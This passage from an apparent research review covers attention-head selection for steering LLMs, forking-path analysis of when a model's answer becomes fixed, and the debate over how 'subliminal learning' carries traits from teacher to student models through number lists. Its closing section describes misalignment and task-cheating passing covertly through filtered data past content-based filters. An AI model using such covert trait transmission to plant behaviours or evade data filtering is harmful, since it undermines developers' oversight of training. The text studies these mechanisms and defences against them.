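Here $\pi$ is the probability of the whole response, so its logarithm is a sum over all the tokens. A slight preference for verse at each of a hundred tokens therefore adds up. Suppose patching one head gives log-probabilities of −150 for the verse and −90 for the prose, for a score of −60. If another head gives −140 and −95, it scores −45 and ranks higher, even though prose remains far more probable. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched model's score, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that score is the same for every head. GCM averages the scores over 50 pairs of prompts, ranks the heads, and steers the top few per cent together.

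A cheaper variant, attribution patching, applies to heads the gradient approximation that EAP uses for edges:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(Z) = \nabla_z \log \frac{\pi(r_{\mathrm{verse}})}{\pi(r_{\mathrm{prose}})} \cdot (z_{\mathrm{verse}} - z_{\mathrm{prose}}).$$

The February version of the paper reverses the terms in the final difference, which would rank the most useful heads last. This is probably a misprint, since the variant performed as well as full patching. A third variant sets each head's output to zero and needs no verse prompt.

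Ranking heads one at a time may not identify the best group of heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the indirect effect measured by activation patching also includes interactions with other components, so a head can get credit for an effect that depends on other heads.

Besides verse, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The refusal pairs differ in one word, as in instructions to plant a flower or a bomb, and steering is meant to make the model refuse the harmless request. In the sycophancy pairs, a user who loves or hates a haiku asks for a critique of it, and steering is meant to make the model more critical of a haiku the user loves. This makes the model respond as if the user disliked the poem, so it doesn't remove the sycophancy.

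The three models were SOLAR (10.7 billion parameters), OLMo-2 (13 billion) and Qwen1.5 (14 billion). Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared heads chosen by GCM with heads chosen at random or by linear probes. They tested each selection method with three steering methods: difference-in-means; mean steering, which overwrites a head's output with its scaled average on the contrasting prompts; and ReFT, which learns an edit from examples. They ran each combination at ten strengths and twelve proportions of heads, for 16,200 experiments in all. A response counted as a success only if a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

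The table gives success rates averaged over all strengths and proportions.

| Setting | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Zeroing heads | Linear probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, tasks and steering methods | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Verse, SOLAR, difference-in-means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Verse, SOLAR, mean steering | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
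| Sycophancy, SOLAR, mean steering | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

On average, both patching variants beat the probes by six points. These averages include settings nobody would use, and one of the twelve proportions is 100%, where every ranking selects the same heads. At the best setting for verse with difference-in-means, GCM succeeded on 94% to 96% of prompts in all three models while steering 8% or 9% of the heads.

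But the probes won in some cases. For verse in Qwen with mean steering, they scored 0.45 against 0.20 for GCM, and the same reversal appears in SOLAR. The February abstract said that GCM "consistently outperforms" probes with a small set of heads, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues dropped "consistently" when they revised it in April. GCM's advantage depends on the steering method. At least one GCM variant significantly beat the baseline in 94% of 18 comparisons with difference-in-means, 78% with mean steering, and only 44% with ReFT. ReFT learns from examples, which can apparently make up for a poor choice of heads. These percentages also count a win for any of three GCM variants, which gives GCM three chances in each comparison.

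The paper's very small p-values (around $10^{-43}$ against probes) are weaker evidence than they look, because the tests treat 3,240 settings as separate pairs even though the settings reuse the same three models and the same 50 prompts per task. The head rankings and steering vectors also came from those prompts. On new datasets, success fell to 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. The drop for sycophancy is the most informative, because on the original haiku prompts even a random 3% of heads had been enough for a 100% success rate. Those prompts all contain the same "love" or "hate" sentence, so a vector made from them may capture little beyond it.

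Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also report that steering every head at once worked as well as steering selected heads for some models and tasks. They expect careful selection to matter more when controlling several concepts together, but they didn't test this. For now, the GCM results are good evidence that whole responses can guide the choice of heads, but weaker evidence that choosing heads is necessary.

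### When an answer becomes hard to change

GCM applies its vectors to the prompt, before the model has written anything. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens if steering starts later, partway through a chain of reasoning. Zur is the first of the paper's four authors, and it appeared at the same ICML workshop as the early version of GCM.

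They needed to know how settled the answer was at each token, and used a method called Forking Paths Analysis, which Eric Bigelow, a co-author, had developed with others. A model first writes one response, the base path. At each token, the researcher keeps the text up to that point, tries the likely alternatives for the next token, and lets the model finish the response many times from each. The outcome distribution at token $t$ is the average of the final answers, weighted by probability:

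$$o_t = \mathbb{E}_{w,s}\big[R(x^*_{<t},\, w,\, x^{(s)}_{>t})\big],$$

where $x^*_{<t}$ is the text so far, $w$ the next token, $x^{(s)}_{>t}$ a sampled continuation, and $R$ the answer it reaches. Suppose the next word is "profit" with probability 0.7 and "loss" with probability 0.3. If 80% of continuations from "profit" and 10% from "loss" end in answer B, then B has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

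The main example is a word problem. A book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the question is what profit or loss a price of 25.75 would bring. The book cost 25, so the right answer is B, a 3% profit. Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, calculated the cost correctly but then went on to "calculate the loss" and chose D, a 3% loss. At token 114, the word "loss", the outcome distribution shifted sharply from B to D.

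To steer towards B, Zur and colleagues sampled 500 responses that ended in B and 500 that didn't, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They added this vector from a given token of the base path onward and sampled ten continuations. They measured success as the share of continuations that reached B minus the unsteered probability of B. Steering worked fairly well up to token 114, and then its success fell abruptly to almost zero.

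Across the tokens of this example, steering success and the unsteered probability of B had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales. The average over four examples was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain of the answer. But the correlation is with the probability of the target answer, not with uncertainty, and a model that gives B a probability of 95% is quite certain. The narrower reading is that steering can bring about B while the model still has a real chance of answering B without steering.

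Four examples from one small model are very little evidence, and the hundreds of tokens in them don't add much because neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text. A single drop in the same place on both curves is enough to produce a sizeable correlation. Ten continuations per token give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Zur and colleagues chose questions on which the model's most common answer came up in only four to six of ten trials, so the results may not apply to easier questions. Steering that starts later also has less text left to influence, which would explain a gradual decline but not a sudden one at the token where the answer shifts.

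Their second experiment tested whether the model's activations contain information about the answers it might still reach. For ten algebra problems, they trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution from Llama's activations at each token. As a control, they trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) as it read the same text. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the true distribution (0 is perfect). At layer 8, the loss was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

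Most of what the probes could predict was therefore available from the text alone. The remaining gap may reflect information about Llama's next steps that is present only in Llama, but Gemma is also smaller and may represent the text less well. A larger control model would help separate these explanations. The probes were also trained and tested on tokens from the same responses, which makes the task easier for both models.

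### Follow-ups in 2026

Forking Paths Analysis can take millions of tokens for a single response, which is why the steering study was so small. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce the computation the analysis requires. Zur is second of ten authors. They analysed 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them trained for reasoning, and generated 1.77 billion tokens.

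With hundreds of samples at each position, the outcome distribution was smooth nearly everywhere, with sudden changes at a few forking points. Most of the jaggedness in smaller samples was noise, which shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as theory predicts. Bigelow and colleagues therefore detect the forking points first, then pool neighbouring samples between them. For Llama, measured at every fourth token, this made 30 samples per position about as accurate as 100.

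This makes the evidence for sudden forks much stronger. It also suggests that only the large jumps in the earlier curves are worth interpreting. However, only 21 questions had forks that moved at least a fifth of the probability in one step, and on those questions the smoothing did slightly worse than the raw data. *Forking Fast* doesn't test steering, so in Zur's published work the link between forks and steering still depends on the four examples.

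*How Language Models Fail* (2026), by other researchers, defines a related turning point, the commitment point, as the position in a reasoning trace where signs of uncertainty best predict failure. Some failures have no such point because the signs keep getting more informative until the end of the trace, so some responses may have no equivalent of token 114.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steers how committed a model is to its answer. Reasoning models often propose an answer and then backtrack to reconsider it. Adding a "confidence" vector at the last token of the proposal changed how often they backtracked, and did so more reliably than rewriting the text to sound more or less sure. After a fork, making the model reconsider may therefore work better than pushing it towards a particular answer.

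## Does token entanglement explain subliminal learning?

A language model can accidentally pick up a behaviour from unrelated training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

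Preferences for other animals and for trees passed to students in the same way. So did misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Code and written-out reasoning also transmitted traits. But numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model and not students based on Qwen2.5. Traits passed between different models only for one pair of OpenAI models, which probably shared a checkpoint. The signal therefore seemed specific to a model rather than something any model could learn.

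Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a first-order version of the reasoning. Let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and $J$ the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and

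$$(J^\top J\Delta)\cdot\Delta = |J\Delta|^2 \ge 0.$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. But the theorem doesn't establish how much of a trait will transfer. It also doesn't cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt, as in the owl experiment, because $\Delta$ is then zero.

### From "owl" to "087" and back

In the 2025 blog post *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and four colleagues proposed that single tokens carry a teacher's preference to its student. Their hypothesis has three steps. First, a teacher told to love owls gives the token "owl" a higher probability, even while it writes numbers. Second, this raises the probability of certain number tokens, such as "087", which then appear more often in the training data. Third, a student that learns to write "087" more often also comes to favour "owl". They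 call pairs such as "owl" and "087" entangled tokens.

The proposed cause lies in the unembedding. A token's logit is the dot product of its row $u_i$ with the final activation $h$:

$$z_i = u_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Anything that pushes $h$ towards the row for "owl" also raises the logit of every token whose row overlaps with it. The table shows this with made-up three-dimensional vectors.

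| Token | Row | Logit change after adding (2, 0, 0), towards "owl" | Logit change after adding (1.2, 0, 1.6), towards "087" |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 0, 0) | +2 | +1.2 |
| 087 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | +1.2 | +2 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 412 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | +1.28 |

The push towards "owl" multiplies the probability of "087" relative to "412" by about 3.3, since $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$. The push towards "087" raises the probability of "owl" relative to "cat" by the same factor. The link works in both directions because a dot product is symmetric.

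Zur and colleagues argue that some overlap is inevitable. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions in its final activation, so the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix can't all be at right angles to one another, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. The resulting changes in probability may be tiny, but the training sets are large. If "087" went from 0.1% to 0.33% of the numbers, it would appear about 100 times in 30,000 numbers instead of 30.

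### Evidence from prompts and datasets

To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen-2.5 7B to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the numbers with the highest probability among the possible answers. When they instead told the model "You love the number 23", the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This method, which they call subliminal prompting, requires no training. It worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for fine-tuning in the original experiments.

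Bears, cats and penguins responded to both methods, while bulls, dogs and lions responded to neither. Zur and colleagues infer that entanglement drives both effects. But which animal preferences fail to transfer depends partly on the student's training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for eagles hardly transferred at LoRA rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues had used, but transferred strongly at rank 64. The rank sets how many independent directions the added matrices can use.

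The number datasets from the original experiments provide more direct evidence for the second step. For most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in that animal's dataset than in the others, often enough to identify the animal from the counts. This shows that the teacher's animal preference affects how often it generates these numbers, but not that the student learns from those frequencies.

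Zur and colleagues also tried to block the transfer by restricting the teacher to tokens with a probability above 5%. In GPT-4.1 nano, this lowered the rate at which the preference for owls transferred from 60% to about 28%. The filter removes all rare tokens, entangled or not, so the drop doesn't show which of them mattered. They write in the post that entanglement "explains subliminal learning's mechanism", but the filtering result supports only their weaker statement, a few lines later, that low-probability tokens "don't fully explain" the phenomenon.

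In June 2026, the post's website still carried a notice that a new version would appear within a week or two. A successor had already appeared. *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper with Zur as the first of ten authors, is listed in the bibliography of *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026).

### Order, overlap and the logit lens

When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each response, most of the transfer disappeared. Shuffling leaves the frequencies of single tokens unchanged, so it shouldn't have this effect if those frequencies carry the preference.

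Newer evidence complicates this objection. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then built new lists by drawing each number at random according to those frequencies, independently of the prompt and the numbers before it. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three variants of Pythia-160M, and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models with a billion parameters. Frequencies alone can therefore transmit much of a preference, at least in some small models without instruction training. But this doesn't establish that overlapping rows are the cause, because anything that shifts the teacher's activations could change how often it writes each number.

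Another objection is that random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles. The typical cosine between two of them is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for $d$ = 4,000, far below the 0.6 in the made-up example. A shortage of dimensions therefore doesn't force large overlaps, so training would have to produce them.

Small overlaps could still matter for the few tokens that overlap most with "owl", which are the ones the search for entangled tokens picks out. Llama-3.1 has 1,110 number tokens, and if their rows were random, the largest overlap with "owl" would be about 0.05. If a prompt pushed the activation along the "owl" row far enough to raise the logit of "owl" by 20, the logit of the number with the largest overlap would rise by about 1, which would nearly triple its odds against a number with no overlap.

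Madl provides evidence against the bottleneck itself as the cause. In Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, transfer through overlapping rows tended to grow with model size. If the bottleneck were the cause, transfer should have shrunk, because larger models have wider activations for the same vocabulary, which leaves more room for the rows and should reduce interference.

The third objection comes from an informal experiment with the logit lens, a method that applies the unembedding to a model's intermediate layers. One researcher prompted Llama-3.2 (1 billion parameters) to love an animal and tracked the logits across layers. Compared with a neutral prompt, the animal's logit rose steadily, while those of its supposedly entangled numbers stayed almost flat. For a given animal, the prompt also shifted all the number logits by similar amounts, so the entangled numbers may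 just have been the upper end of a noisy distribution. However, this was one night's work on a small model, and a small overlap would produce only a small rise. Picking the numbers with the highest logits also can't explain why prompting with one of them makes the animal more likely, since the numbers were chosen without testing that effect.

### What prompting a fixed model can show

Subliminal prompting does not change the model's weights, and the number passes through every layer before it affects the answer. The result for "23" and "cat" therefore shows that the model links the two, but not that the link lies in the unembedding. Zur and colleagues did not report the overlap between the two tokens' unembedding rows.

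Velmurugan tested whether numbers whose rows overlap more with an animal's row also make the model more likely to name that animal when the prompt says to love those numbers. The test covered two sizes of Llama-3.1, 18 animals and all 1,110 number tokens. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion one, which correspond to only about 4% and 1% of the variation. The drop with size is fairly certain (its 95% interval is 0.035 to 0.127), and the correlation fell for 14 of the 18 animals.

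Velmurugan also ran an activation patching experiment, copying the activation at the answer position from one number prompt into another. Doing this halfway through the smaller model barely changed the final animal scores, but halfway through the 70-billion-parameter model, the copied activation mostly determined them. This means that in the larger model, much of the computation linking the number to the animal happens well before the unembedding.

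A further problem is that Qwen models split numbers into digits, so "23" is two tokens and has no row of its own. Entanglement predicts that numbers that become more probable after an animal prompt should also do more to raise the animal's probability. Velmurugan tested this in two small Qwen3 models by scoring three-digit numbers digit by digit, and found slightly negative correlations between the two effects (−0.050 and −0.048).

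A student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, offers similar evidence. An entangled number raised the probability of an animal from 1% to 93%. The probability was still 75% when the number was written in Roman numerals, 71% in Chinese and 34% in Thai. The model apparently responds to something about the number itself, which different tokens can express.

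### What the student learns in training

None of these prompting experiments shows what happens when a student's weights change. The most direct evidence against entanglement in training comes second-hand. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and others showed subliminal learning persists even when training uses only tokens that are not entangled. Schrodi and others traced the signal to a small number of "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. If that is right, entangled tokens are not necessary for the transfer.

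Blank and colleagues add their own objection. If training simply made the token "cat" more probable, a student should also name the cat when asked for its least favourite animal, but it never does. The student seems to learn a preference, which affects its answers differently depending on the question.

They propose that the teacher's prompt acts like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar one. They computed the teacher's vector as the difference in its mean activations between the trait prompt and a neutral prompt, and the student's as the average change that fine-tuning caused. The two vectors became more similar during training. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the change along the student's vector after training removed more than half of the student's preference.

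This account also predicts which animal preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the effect of adding the teacher's vector directly to the model correlated with the effect of subliminal learning (rank correlation 0.75). But Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia-160M a similar correlation disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect and that their main results became less clear with longer training. The experiments that remove a vector are better evidence for their account than the correlation is, because they test causation.

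Steering vectors and entanglement are compatible. In the made-up example, the push (2, 0, 0) is a steering vector, and the unembedding determines which tokens' logits it raises. Madl tested this combination by training models to favour one token, such as "seven", and hiding that token from the student's training objective. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability of "seven" still rose from under 0.01% to about 50%. A single direction in the activations, read through the unembedding, accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's logit rose. When Madl removed the overlap between the token's unembedding row and its closest neighbours, transfer fell below 0.1%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

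This is causal evidence that overlapping rows can carry a trait. However, the neighbours of "seven" are words like "eight" and "nine", and those of "owl" include "eagle", so they are related in meaning, unlike "owl" and "087". Madl also tested number sequences, using a preference for one digit. The student's probability for that digit rose from 0.015% to only 1.7%, and again fell to zero without the overlap. Madl concludes that the geometry plays a part in number sequences but doesn't claim that it is the main carrier. The experiment didn't test whether numbers can carry a preference for an animal through overlapping rows.

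Two other results partly support a role for entanglement in training. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* examines preferences for certain answer letters, such as always choosing "B". In Qwen2.5-7B, the geometry of the rows predicted which letters would transfer most strongly, although hiding the divergence tokens reduced the transfer to within noise. Velmurugan compared row overlap with published training outcomes for 16 animals and found a rank correlation of 0.56, which did not pass the study's threshold for significance, while steering strength had a higher correlation of 0.77 with the outcomes.

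Zur and colleagues had suggested that transfer fails when no token is strongly entangled with the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer a different explanation. If a teacher with prompt $s^*$ wrote the data, the expected training loss under any other prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p_{s^*})\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{s^*} \,\|\, p_s)\big].$$

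The first term, the randomness of the teacher's own answers, is the same for every $s$. The second measures how far the predictions under $s$ are from the teacher's, and it is zero when $s = s^*$, so in principle one can identify the prompt from the numbers. Hu and colleagues searched for low-loss prompts in plain language and found ones that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts with Qwen. The search also worked on some datasets that had failed to change a student, which shows that the signal was present in them even though the student hadn't learned it. When they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors, transfer became stronger and appeared in models that had shown none.

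### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Much of this evidence comes from students trained with LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that transfer first rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 13% with an empty one. Overlap between unembedding rows is the same under every prompt, so it can't explain this difference on its own.

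Blank and colleagues likewise saw no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. They also found that transfer required an adaptive optimizer, which scales the step for each weight separately. Tang and colleagues have since found that preferences can transfer in Pythia-160M when all the weights are trained with plain gradient descent, which is not adaptive, although this needed a much higher learning rate. LoRA evidently makes transfer easier in the chat models that others tested, but "artifact" is too strong a word because the effect also occurs without LoRA.

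There is also now evidence that the teacher and student don't always need to share a base model. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia experiments, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher exceeded every control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When the student's base model had different starting weights and a different order of training data from the teacher's, 19% did so, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Transfer between unrelated models is possible but usually very small.

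### Safety concerns and defences

Zur and colleagues warn that subliminal learning could plant hidden behaviours in deployed models, pass on private information undetected, or spread misalignment from one model to another. Developers often train models on the output of other models, after filtering out anything objectionable. Cloud and colleagues point out that this filtering may fail because it is based on the content of the output, while traits pass through its statistical patterns. In their example, a model that has learned to cheat on its tasks writes innocent-looking reasoning, and models trained on that reasoning become more likely to cheat.

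As a defence, Zur and colleagues suggest identifying the tokens entangled with a sensitive concept and removing them from the data. They note that this would be difficult for abstract concepts such as deception, which may be entangled with clusters of tokens that nobody knows how to find. Madl's experiment on sycophancy suggests that some traits don't depend on such tokens. A student acquired 63% of its teacher's tendency to agree with false claims even though the words marking agreement or correction were hidden from training. Hiding their closest neighbours as well reduced this only to 59%. Training just the output matrix transferred 8%, so most of the trait passed through the rest of the network, and removing entangled tokens would not stop it.

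Searching for a prompt that explains the data doesn't require knowing which tokens matter. Hu and colleagues diluted number lists from a biased teacher with unrelated data, and their search identified the trait whenever the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. It was less reliable when they had given the teacher its trait by steering instead of prompting.
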